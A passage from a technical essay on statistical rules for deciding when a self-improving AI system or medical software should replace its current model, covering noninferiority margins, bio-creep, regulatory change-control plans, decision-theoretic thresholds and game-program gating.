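Telling the gates apart by their final gains would take many more runs. Given the spread in these results, detecting a true difference of 1.2 points with 80% power would take about 19 seeds per setting, but Gao and colleagues used five. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where the gain from a complete improvement run had a standard deviation of 11.9 points over 27 runs. Detecting an average gain of 10 points would take 14 such runs, 5 points would take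 47, and 3 points would take 126. Scoring each finished agent more times may help little, because most of the spread may come from differences between improvement runs.

### Loosening and tightening TRUST

Gao and colleagues then varied TRUST's settings one at a time on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, again with five seeds. The defaults were a tolerated loss of 10 points, a 30% limit on the share of unacceptable changes, and an allowance of 0.01 for reused questions.

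| Setting changed | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were false |
|---|---|---|
| None (defaults) | 11.6 ± 1.3 | 10% |
| Tolerated loss 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Tolerated loss 5 points | 4.9 ± 3.0 | 0% |
| Tolerated loss 15 points | 11.6 ± 2.9 | 58% |
| Limit 10% | 6.8 ± 2.8 | 0% |
| Limit 50% | 11.3 ± 1.6 | 18% |
| No reuse allowance | 11.0 ± 1.9 | 23% |
| Reuse allowance 0.03 | 7.1 ± 3.0 | 0% |
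| Reuse allowance 0.05 | 2.8 ± 2.8 | 0% |

(The ± values are standard errors.)

When no loss is tolerated, TRUST requires evidence of a real improvement, and it accepted no candidates. In the first round it needs an e-value of 100. For right-or-wrong answers, its mixture of bets reaches that only after 11 wins without a loss, a lead of more than 27 points on 40 questions. No gate gained more than about 12 points over a whole run in this setting. PACE also requires evidence of a real improvement, but it tests each candidate at 5% and gained 10.2 points. TRUST therefore missed most of the possible improvement because it controls errors over the whole run with only 40 questions per round.

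Tightening any setting reduced the gain, whereas loosening it mostly added false acceptances without changing the gain much. With a tolerated loss of 15 points, more than half of the accepted changes were false, yet the average final gain was the same as with the defaults. The looser setting was riskier, however, because the largest fall averaged 5.3 points, compared with 0.02 with the defaults.

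The defaults gave the highest gain in this table or came within 0.01 points of it. Gao and colleagues measured these gains on the test questions used in the main comparison and do not explain how they chose the defaults. If they chose them after seeing such results, TRUST's lead in this setting is partly due to picking defaults that happened to score well on these questions. The language model that divides the error budget made no clear difference. The final score was 44.9% with it and 43.8% without it, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points.

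### A guard that needs two improvements

The guard in *ScienceClaw*, which requires at least two improved validation episodes, shows the same trade-off. When a change affects two episodes, the guard cuts the acceptance rate for useless changes from 17% to 1%. But it also cuts the rate for a useful change, which improves each episode with probability 0.5 and worsens it with probability 0.1, from 65% to 25%.

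If one change in ten is useful, 70% of the changes accepted without the guard would be false, compared with 26% with it. But the guard also makes the loop miss three in four useful changes, instead of about one in three. If the guard requires three improved episodes and the validation set has only two, it can never accept a change. This mistake is easy to make when copying a threshold from a larger validation set.

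These rates come from a model, and the system's actual record was better. It accepted 70 of 161 candidates over seven rounds and kept improving on tasks from separate datasets. The experiments did not include a version without the guard, so they do not show how many useful changes the guard blocked.

More validation data would recover most of the loss. If the same useful change affected four episodes instead of two, it would pass the guard 67% of the time, slightly more often than it passed the greedy rule with two. A useless change would pass the guard about 5% of the time, compared with 17% for the greedy rule.

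## Is it enough to show that the new model is not worse?

Sometimes a candidate doesn't need to score higher than the incumbent, for instance because it is cheaper to run. A noninferiority test requires only evidence that it is not much worse. The gate accepts the candidate if the lower confidence bound on its gain is above −m, where m is the noninferiority margin, the largest loss the operator will tolerate. In the running example, the candidate with 10 wins and 6 losses failed the ordinary test, but its lower bound is −2.5 points, so it would pass with a margin of 3 points.

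The null hypothesis is now that the candidate is worse by at least the margin, and alpha limits the chance of accepting such a candidate. With a standard error of 4 points, a margin of 10 points and a 5% test, the candidate passes if the measured difference is above −10 + 1.645 × 4 = −3.4 points. The table compares the chances of passing this test and an ordinary test for improvement, using the bell-curve approximation.

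| True difference (points) | Noninferiority test, margin 10 | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 97% | 26% |
| 0 | 80% | 5% |
| −2 | 64% | 1.6% |
| −5 | 35% | 0.2% |
| −10 | 5% | under 0.01% |

The test is easy to pass here only because the margin is wide. With 100 questions, ten points is about the smallest margin that gives an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing. The earlier formula for the number of questions still applies if the margin replaces the true gain, so a 2-point margin requires about 2,500 questions if the versions disagree on 16% of them. The operator should choose the margin before seeing any results, based on how much loss users can tolerate. A margin chosen to suit the available data may allow a loss that nobody would knowingly accept.

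### When a small loss is acceptable

A lower cost is the most common reason to accept a slightly worse score. *VideoEvolve* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the instructions and code around a fixed model that finds events in videos. On one benchmark, the full rewritten version scored 50.7 with 1.73 model calls per question, while a version with only the new instructions scored 50.4 with 1.00 calls. Many users would give up 0.3 points to save two-fifths of the calls. On another benchmark, the instructions-only version scored 1.9 points lower and saved about half the calls, so the choice depends on how large a loss the margin allows.

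A noninferiority test also suits a candidate that covers more cases, such as a scan-reading model that accepts images from a second type of machine. The operator wants to know whether it still reads images from the original type about as well as before.

A gate can also combine the two kinds of test, requiring both a gain in accuracy and no more than a small loss on a safety score. Each test can use the full 5% level because the candidate must pass both. A candidate that truly fails one of the conditions has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing the gate. SAGE's cap on broken items has a similar purpose to the safety test, but it limits the observed losses without allowing for chance.

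The absence of new mistakes on a small set of safety questions is weak evidence that the candidate is as safe as the current model. If the candidate makes no new mistakes on 100 questions and corrects none, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, and the candidate passes however small the margin. But a candidate that newly fails 3% of such questions would show no new failures on 100 of them about 5% of the time. Ruling out a new failure rate of 1% at the same 5% level takes about 300 questions with no new failures.

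### Ten small losses

The margin limits the loss from one replacement, but several losses can add up. Suppose each accepted candidate is 2 points worse than the model it replaces. Every replacement is within a 10-point margin, so none of them is an error under the test, but after ten replacements the model has lost 20 points. If each candidate has a 64% chance of passing, ten replacements take about 16 rounds. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved.

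Dividing an error budget among the tests doesn't prevent this, because it only limits the chance of accepting candidates that are worse by more than the margin. More questions don't help either. With 10,000 questions, a candidate 2 points worse is almost certain to pass, and one 9 points worse passes 80% of the time.

Whether the model declines depends on the proposer. If gains and losses of 5 points are equally common, the gate accepts 98% of the gains and 35% of the losses, so the model improves on average. But in Hu and Tang's loops, most later rewrites made the system worse. In the earlier example where every proposal loses 1 point, the noninferiority gate accepts 73% of them, and the model loses about 15 points over 20 rounds, nearly twice as much as under the greedy gate. TRUST's tolerance of 10 points could allow the same kind of decline.

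### Approval policies for medical software

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers update approved medical software by following a procedure agreed in advance, but it didn't specify which updates the procedure should approve. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) treats this decision as online hypothesis testing, in which tests arrive one after another and the policy must limit errors over the whole sequence. At each step, the manufacturer proposes a model. The proposal may depend on all earlier data and decisions, and the model may be worse than the current one. The policy tests it only on patient data collected after the proposal, which avoids reusing test data.

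They call an update acceptable if it is noninferior to a reference model on every measure and better on at least one. In their simulations, the measures are sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), each with a noninferiority margin of 5 points.

This rule can still allow bio-creep. Suppose one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, and the next does the reverse. Each is acceptable compared with the model before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore count an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model. They compare six policies:

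- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Fixed** keeps the original model.
- **Reset** tests each update against the last approved model at the 5% level.
- **Baseline** tests each update against the original model at the 5% level.
- **BAC**, for "bad approval count", tests each update against every approved model. It limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window, here 15 steps long, to 0.2.
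- **BABR**, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", allows more bad approvals as the number of demonstrated improvements grows.

Of the policies that approve updates, only BAC and BABR guarantee control of bad approvals. BAC tests a candidate against the approved models from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. To be approved, a bad candidate must pass the test against the first model it is not an acceptable replacement for, and the chance of that is at most the test's significance level. All the comparisons for one candidate can therefore use the same level without further correction. BAC keeps the sum of the levels within the window at or below 0.2, so new tests can use the share of old tests that have left the window. With an infinite window, old tests would never leave, and later updates would have little chance of approval.

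BABR also tests whether an approved model is better than the last "benchmark". If so, the model becomes the new benchmark and the policy's error budget increases. Approval alone does not increase the budget, because a manufacturer could then keep adding to it by switching back and forth between two models that are acceptable replacements for each other.

The table shows the average of sensitivity and specificity, in percent, over 50 simulated runs per setting. The first two columns of results give the final model's score, and the last two give the average score over the whole run.

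| Policy | Slow decline, final | Rise and fall, final | Retraining on more data, average | Large gains, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | chance level | 71.2 | 92.5 | 79.0 |
| Reset | 71.7 | 80.1 | 86.0 | 77.1 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 77.9 |
| BAC | 78.0 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 78.0 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 63.1 | 68.2 |

In the first setting, the manufacturer alternated for 200 steps between the two kinds of update described above. Reset approved about nine updates and ended with a specificity of 71.9% and a sensitivity of 71.5%, compared with 78.7% and 78.8% for the original model. In its worst window it averaged 1.18 bad approvals, about six times BAC's limit. BAC and BABR approved about one update each and lost about 1 point.

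In the second setting, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved. Baseline did badly because a model that is already much better than the original can get a lot worse and still pass. It approved about 42 updates, and its worst window contained 6.3 bad approvals on average. Reset, which had failed in the first setting, did best, slightly ahead of BAC and BABR.

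The last two columns show the cost of caution. When the manufacturer retrained on growing data, BAC and BABR averaged about 2 points less than Reset over the run, although all the updating policies ended within half a point of one another. With large gains available, they averaged between 1 and 2 points less than Reset. (The text says that the final models under BABR and Reset differed by 4% in that setting, but the results table gives them the same final scores.)

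The guarantees assume that patients and data sources stay much the same. When Feng, Emerson and Simon let the ranking of the models change over time, BAC ended with a specificity and sensitivity of about 63%, while the original model, left unchanged, scored 77%. In the published version (2021), they suggest tracking the scores of all earlier proposals to check that their order is stable. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder problem of controlling errors while the data change.

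### Keeping a fixed point of comparison

The simplest protection against bio-creep is to test each candidate against both the incumbent and the original model. Suppose again that every proposal is 2 points worse than the incumbent, each round uses fresh questions, and every comparison has a standard error of 4 points. If candidates are compared only with the incumbent, performance falls by 20 points in about 16 rounds. If they must also be shown to be within 10 points of the original, the average loss over the same number of rounds is at most about 8 points, and further losses become increasingly unlikely. A candidate 12 points below the original passes that comparison only 1.6% of the time.

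The reference also needs to move up as the model improves, or the gate will have Baseline's problem. BABR does this by replacing its benchmark only after a test shows an improvement. An operator could similarly allow a few noninferior replacements, then accept no more changes until a new model is shown to beat the last benchmark.

Another way to limit the total loss is to divide an allowance among the replacements, but this takes far more questions than testing each new model directly against the original. Dividing 10 points among ten replacements leaves a margin of 1 point each, and each test then needs about 9,900 questions if the two models disagree on 16% of them. A test against the original can use the full 10-point margin, so it needs about 100 questions at the same rate of disagreement, and about 250 even if later versions came to disagree with the original on 40% of questions.

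VideoEvolve combines several of these checks. A candidate must first score higher than the incumbent on one batch of videos. On a second batch, it may do worse than the incumbent only within set limits, and the gate also checks its quality against a fixed reference version. The final system outperformed the starting version on all five benchmarks, but Luo and colleagues did not run the search without the fixed reference, so its contribution is unknown.

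*MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence for comparing with a fixed original model, though its rule requires an improvement. The system adapts medical imaging models to new hospitals, using only 12 labelled images for most classification tasks. An agent tries several adaptations, and a gate compares each with the pretrained model. For most candidates, the gate resamples the gains on the labelled images 2,000 times and requires the 10th percentile to exceed zero, which is more lenient than a 5% test. Some candidates must also reach a minimum gain.

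The comparison covered 52 decisions, from 13 tasks with four different draws of labelled images each. Choosing the highest-scoring model led to 13 harmful replacements, while MedAdaptAgent's gate allowed 9 from the same candidates and labels. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.827 to 0.839, and the worst loss fell from 0.343 to 0.184.

The reduction from 13 to 9 could still be luck. In the most favorable case, the gate avoided four harmful replacements and added none, which gives an exact one-sided p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06. The 52 decisions also reuse the same 13 tasks, so they are not independent. In addition, the count treats all losses alike, although in one set of 13 decisions the three harmful replacements lowered the area by 0.107, 0.012 and a negligible 0.002.

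Nine harmful replacements in 52 is still a high rate. The search and the gate use the same labelled images, and the gate measures the probability assigned to the correct answer, which can rise while the area under the curve falls. Gu and colleagues describe the thresholds as heuristic and say that using them to limit the risk of harm would require separate calibration.

The gate can also reject a useful update. In one experiment on spleen scans, an adapted model improved substantially on the test scans, but the gate kept the pretrained model because the gain on the two scans used for selection was 0.028, below the required 0.05.

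### What regulators ask of planned updates

The FDA's current advice dates from August 2025 and updates a version from December 2024. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes to AI software reviewed along with the device. It recommends that the plan contain three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
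2. The methods for developing, validating and introducing them.
3. An assessment of their impact, including benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing submission for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission. The guidance is a set of recommendations, as FDA guidance generally is, so a manufacturer may use another approach that meets the law.

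The impact assessment offers some protection against bio-creep. StarFish Medical, a device design company, says the assessment should compare the modified model with the original and consider the combined effect of all the changes. A manufacturer that compared each update only with the previous one would miss a gradual decline.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) covers the statistical side in more detail. It calls for acceptance criteria that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". The plan may specify a statistical test for each change and, where relevant, tests of the changes combined. An updated model must still meet the performance requirements of the previously authorised software, and the plan should ensure that a change that fails its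 criteria is not introduced. The document leaves the margin and significance level to each plan.

*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's regulator, the NMPA, uses significance differently. Retraining on new data counts as a major change, which requires a new submission, if performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. Otherwise, the manufacturer can handle the change internally. The registered version provides a fixed reference, but the rule treats a non-significant result as evidence that little has changed. With a standard error of 4 points and a two-sided 5% test, a model that is truly 5 points worse would avoid review about 76% of the time. A smaller test set would increase that chance, but it would make a noninferiority test with a fixed margin harder to pass.

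## How strict should the switching rule be?

Most of the gates described so far use a 5% significance level, but the theory of testing gives no reason to prefer that number. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) lists this among the objections that Manski and Tetenov raised in 2016 to choosing medical treatments by significance test. The usual design allows a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a better one, and a doctor who cares only about patients has no obvious reason to want that imbalance.

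### The case for taking the higher score

Suppose that switching takes no money or effort, a point lost matters as much as a point gained, and candidates are as likely to help as to harm. Any candidate with a measured lead is then more likely to be better than worse, and its expected true gain is positive. A significance test sometimes gives up that gain by keeping the incumbent only because it came first, so the greedy gate gives the best average result.

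That favouritism can greatly reduce the total improvement. Suppose true gains follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the measured gain has a standard error of 4 points, as in the running example. If gains add up, the greedy gate gains about 36 points per 100 candidates, while a 5% test gains about 12.

Some economists reach the same rule without assuming anything about how often candidates help. They judge a rule by its regret, the average loss compared with always choosing the better option, and look for the rule with the smallest regret in the worst case. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews this work, which Charles Manski began in 2004. In 2009 Jörg Stoye showed that when each outcome is either a success or a failure and the two groups are the same size, the best rule by this criterion is to choose the option with more successes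 and toss a coin if they tie.

When the groups differ in size, minimax regret can favour the option with the lower success rate. Stoye's general rule multiplies each group's size by its success rate minus one half, and picks the option with the higher result. An option with 4 successes in 10 trials (−1) therefore beats one with 45 in 100 (−5). *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) criticises minimax regret for such choices. In its data, the rule sometimes adopts a treatment whose estimated effect is negative, and in one case withholds a treatment with a one-sided p-value of 0.041. A gate that gives both versions the same questions avoids unequal groups.

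*Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) gives mistaken adoptions more weight than mistaken rejections, which makes it possible to calculate how much more weight they must have for a given test to be the best rule. Opocher reports that, with normally distributed errors, a one-sided 5% test is best only if a mistaken adoption counts about 102 times as much as a mistaken rejection, and a 1% test only if it counts about 970 times as much.

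The running example, with a standard error of 4 points, shows where the 102 comes from. Mistaken adoption has its largest average loss when the candidate is about 1.7 points worse than the current model. Such a candidate passes a 5% test 2% of the time, for an average loss of 0.03 points. Mistaken rejection has its largest average loss when the candidate is about 6 points better. Such a candidate fails the test 57% of the time, for an average loss of 3.3 points.

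Fixed error rates also don't account for how much is at stake. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives the example of a new treatment that would shorten life by two thirds of a year if inferior and lengthen it by 4 years if superior. With a 5% chance of adopting an inferior treatment and a 20% chance of rejecting a superior one, the expected losses are 1/30 and 4/5 of a year. Swapping the error rates changes the losses to 2/15 and 1/5 of a year, so the larger loss falls by three quarters.

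### When strictness pays

The case for the higher score depends on candidates being harmless on average, and in Hu and Tang's loops they were not, since most later rewrites lowered the score. Let the true gains have mean m and variance t², and let the measured gain x have noise variance s², with bell curves for both. The best estimate of the true gain is then a weighted average of the measurement and the proposer's record:

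(t² × x + s² × m) / (t² + s²)

Switching pays on average when this is above zero, which means

x > −m × s²/t².

Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, prove that no other cut-off has a lower average loss. If the average candidate is 1 point worse than the current model, true gains have a standard deviation of 2 points and the standard error is 4 points, the cut-off is 1 × 4²/2², or 4 points. The candidate with 74 right answers against 70 is exactly at the cut-off, so its expected gain is zero. With four times the data, the standard error halves and the cut-off falls to 1 point. The corresponding significance level rises from 16% to 31%, so no single level suits validation sets of different sizes.

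The table shows the total gain in points per 100 candidates, assuming gains add up and the proposer's quality stays the same. The standard deviation of true gains is 2 points throughout.

| Average true gain | Standard error | Greedy gate | Best bar | 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| −1 | 4 | −6 | 6 | 4 |
| −1 | 2 | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| −2 | 4 | −33 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With 100 questions and a mediocre proposer, the 5% test is close to the best rule, and the greedy gate does worse. The 5% test would be exactly the best rule for 100 questions if the average candidate lost 1.6 points. With 400 questions and the same mediocre proposer, the greedy gate does better than the test.

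A switching cost raises the bar further. If replacing the incumbent costs the equivalent of c points, the estimated true gain must exceed c, and the condition becomes

x > c + (c − m) × s²/t².

If switching is worthwhile only for a true gain of more than 1 point, the required measured gain rises from 4 to 9 points on 100 questions and from 1 to 3 points on 400. A minimum true gain of half a point is enough to justify roughly a 5% significance test on 100 questions. The burden of a one-off migration has to be spread over the time the candidate will be in use. A migration equivalent to losing 10 point-weeks requires a true gain of more than 1 point from a model that will serve ten weeks, but only 0.1 points from one that will serve a hundred.

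Internet companies have run enough experiments to estimate these quantities. Goldberg and Johndrow used eBay's tests from 2016, in which changes to the site lowered revenue by 0.02% on average and the typical standard error was 0.30 percentage points. The best rule was to adopt a change if its estimated gain exceeded 0.04 points, equivalent to a significance level of 45%. They suggest that the 5% level may have survived because teams modify and retest features that fail. 99% of features had at most nine tests, and 45% divided by nine is 5%. But for repeated tests of a feature whose true effect stays the same, they found that the best rule was to pool all the results, with a level of 46% for a single test.

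Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, found much the same at Netflix, where the best significance level was closer to 50% than to 5%. In a simulation with realistic parameters, a significance test lost up to 80% of the achievable return, although its cut-off of 1.96 standard errors makes it a one-sided 2.5% test. For 5% to be right, either launching a change would have to cost about nine times what the average idea loses, which they put at roughly a year's work for several engineers, or losses would have to count about 60 times as much as gains.

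Both companies test ideas that are nearly harmless on average, so their lenient levels do not suit a proposer that usually makes things worse. The formula still applies, but it needs estimates of m and t. A loop can estimate both from its log if the log includes rejected candidates and every candidate was measured on fresh questions. The average measured gain estimates m, and the variance of the measured gains minus s² estimates t². Reliable estimates require many candidates. If 50 candidates have measured gains with a variance of 20, subtracting 16 for noise leaves 4, but the standard error of that figure is also about 4. The bar is therefore partly a guess early in a run, and m will probably fall as the easy improvements run out.

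### Switching when the probability is high enough

Another approach is to switch when the candidate is very probably better by a worthwhile amount. Williams recommends a version of this rule from Benavoli and colleagues (2017). The user defines a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, and then uses the data and a prior to calculate the probabilities that the candidate is better, equivalent or worse. If one of these probabilities reaches a threshold such as 95%, the user accepts that conclusion. Otherwise, the matter stays undecided. Unlike a significance test, this rule lets the user conclude that two versions are practically the same.

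For right-or-wrong answers, Williams's default is to count two models as equivalent if the share of wins is between about 45% and 55%. If every share was equally plausible beforehand, a new model with 10 wins and 6 losses has a probability of about 71% of being better, 21% of being equivalent and 8% of being worse. With 12 wins and 4 losses, the probability of being better rises to about 94%. That result passes the exact test at 5% but narrowly misses the 95% threshold.

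The right threshold again depends on how much a wrong switch loses compared with what a right one gains. If it loses 19 times as much, 95% gives the best average result, and if the two are equal, 50% does. Williams notes that Lacoste and colleagues (2012) used 50%. A 95% threshold is extremely strict when the prior reflects a poor proposer. If candidates are on average 1 point worse than the current model and the other figures are as before, a candidate would need to lead by about 19 points on 100 questions to have a 95% chance of being better at all.

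These rules offer some protection when a loop applies them repeatedly. If the prior matches the proposer's record and every test uses fresh questions, then on average at least 95% of the candidates accepted at a 95% threshold will be better, no matter how many candidates the gate tests. This limits the share of false acceptances, but not the chance of making at least one.

With a flat prior, even the limit on the share of useless acceptances disappears. The 95% rule then behaves much like a 5% test, apart from the margin that the region adds, and most accepted candidates can be useless if real improvements are rare. Williams cites an argument by Gelman and colleagues (2012) that multiple comparisons seldom matter in Bayesian analysis, because two versions are almost never exactly equal. That argument helps little when most candidates are slightly worse. A prior fitted to all the candidates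 together does help, because it pulls lucky scores back towards the average, but Williams recommends tests with flat priors and leaves a joint model of the candidates to future work. No prior fixes the problem of reused questions, because the calculation assumes that the luck in a score has nothing to do with how the proposer came up with the candidate.

### Testing again before deciding

A gate can also run a second test before deciding whether to switch or keep the incumbent. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) derives the rule that minimises worst-case regret, including the cost of the second test. The rule switches if the measured gain is more than a certain number of standard errors above zero, keeps the incumbent if the gain is more than that number below zero, and tests again in between.

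The easier a second test is to run, the wider the middle range of scores that call for one. A threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the usual two-sided 5% level, is right when running an equally precise second test is as bad as losing 0.15% of a standard error in score, or 0.006 points in the running example. If the second test would measure the true difference exactly, the same threshold is right when running it is as bad as losing 7% of a standard error, or 0.28 points. If a second test is never worth running, the rule is again to take the higher score. On this view, a strict threshold makes sense where data are easy to get, but a candidate that misses it should get another test, as should one that scored slightly below the incumbent.

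A small screening test followed by a larger confirmation, as in the Statistical Gödel Machine, uses most of the data on promising candidates. In an example with the earlier proposer, whose average candidate loses 1 point, the gate tests every candidate on 100 questions. Those that score higher than the incumbent get 400 new questions, and the gate applies the best bar to their combined results. About 41% of candidates reach the second stage, so the gate uses 265 questions per candidate on average. This gains about 18 points per 100 candidates, compared with about 15 if every candidate gets 265 questions at once. The screening can be lenient because a useless candidate that passes it only uses up some questions.

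Being able to undo a switch also justifies a less strict rule. Suppose a candidate from the same proposer ties with the incumbent on 100 questions. Its expected true gain is −0.8 points, so a permanent switch would be expected to make results worse. But if the operator could learn the candidate's true gain during the first 5% of its period of use and then keep the better version, the trial would add about 0.3 points on average over the whole period. This is because the operator would remove a bad candidate early and keep a good one for the rest of the period.

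This calculation assumes that the operator notices the harm. A loss of 1 point may take thousands of cases to detect, and by then later changes may depend on the one that needs removing. Rollback also cannot repair harm already done outside the system.

### When the incumbent is ageing

If the world changes, the incumbent gets worse while the operator waits for evidence, and candidates retrained on recent data may be better on average. If their average true gain is +1 point instead of −1 and the test has 100 questions, the operator should switch unless the candidate scores more than 4 points below the incumbent. A 5% significance test would still require the candidate to lead by 6.6 points.

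Old validation data can also favour the wrong model. Suppose a candidate is 5 points better than the existing model on current cases but 3 points worse on last year's, and three quarters of the validation set dates from last year. On average, the candidate will score 1 point worse. Adding more old cases only makes that misleading result more precise. If the set has 100 cases, using only the 25 recent ones removes the bias but doubles the standard error to 8 points. An operator who expects change therefore needs a steady supply of newly labelled cases more than a large archive.

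*The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) studies when a company should stop collecting data for a new model and decide whether to switch to it. The company's current model was trained on plenty of data. The challenger uses a new data source, such as bank records for credit scoring, so it has few examples at first and improves as more arrive. At each review the company can switch, discard the challenger for good, or continue collecting data.

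They model the challenger's advantage per case as g − b/N^α, where N is the number of examples so far, g the eventual advantage, b the initial handicap and α the speed of learning. Switching at time t in a period of length T brings this advantage only for the remaining T − t, so waiting gives a better model but leaves less time to use it. For long periods, the best waiting time grows in proportion to T^(1/(1+α)). With α = 1/2, the best wait is four times as long when the period is eight times as long. In the basic model, costs do not affect the best time to switch, but they determine whether switching is worthwhile.

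The company doesn't know the learning curve in advance, so Digalakis and colleagues compared several practical rules on 705,302 loans from the lending platform LendingClub. The incumbent model used 7 features and the challenger used 29. There were eight reviews as the challenger's data grew from 500 to 127,500 loans. They sampled the loans to create 30 histories. A benchmark that used future information switched at about the fourth review in one scenario and about the sixth in the other.

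- A rule that used confidence bounds on the current advantage was erratic. It sometimes discarded a good challenger in the first three reviews, when the estimates were noisy and often negative.
- A single evaluation at the fourth review did well in the first scenario and badly in the second.
- A rule that extrapolated the recent trend, with an allowance for noise, came close to the benchmark in both.

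A statistically cautious rule thus helps little if it uses only the current score of a model that is still learning. This finding applies more to retrained models than to prompt edits, which don't improve over time. The evidence comes from one set of loans with assumed costs, and the framework assumes that the switch is final and that the incumbent's performance stays constant. If the incumbent were losing accuracy, that would be a reason to switch sooner.

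### Game programs that loosened the gate

Programs that learn board games by playing against themselves replace their networks many times, and the best-known ones used very different switching rules. In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program (Silver et al., 2017), the best network so far generated the training games, and a new network replaced it only by winning more than 55% of 400 games against it. Between equally strong networks, the share of wins has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is two standard errors above an even score, and an equally strong network would pass about 2% of the time. A slightly stronger network, with a true win rate of 52%, would pass only about 11% of the time.

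AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, dropped the gate and always generated games with the latest network. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. KataGo, which David Wu described in 2019, kept a looser gate that required a new network to win at least 100 of 200 games. An equally strong network would pass 53% of the time, but one with a 45% chance of winning each game would pass only about 9% of the time, so this gate mainly keeps out clearly weaker networks.

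The comparison shows that a self-improving system can reach a very high level without a significance test. Because the programs differed in other ways too, we can't tell from it whether dropping the gate made AlphaZero stronger. The conditions also favoured a lenient rule. Further training usually improves a network, so the average candidate is better than the incumbent and the formula puts the bar below zero. In AlphaGo Zero, training continued from the latest network even if it had failed the gate, so rejecting a network did not discard what it had learned. Accepting a worse network by mistake made the training games slightly weaker until the next network arrived.

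Stockfish, by contrast, keeps its strict gate. Its candidates are separate code changes. Many are useless, and each accepted change stays in the program until someone removes it. A loop that edits prompts is closer to Stockfish than to AlphaZero in this respect.
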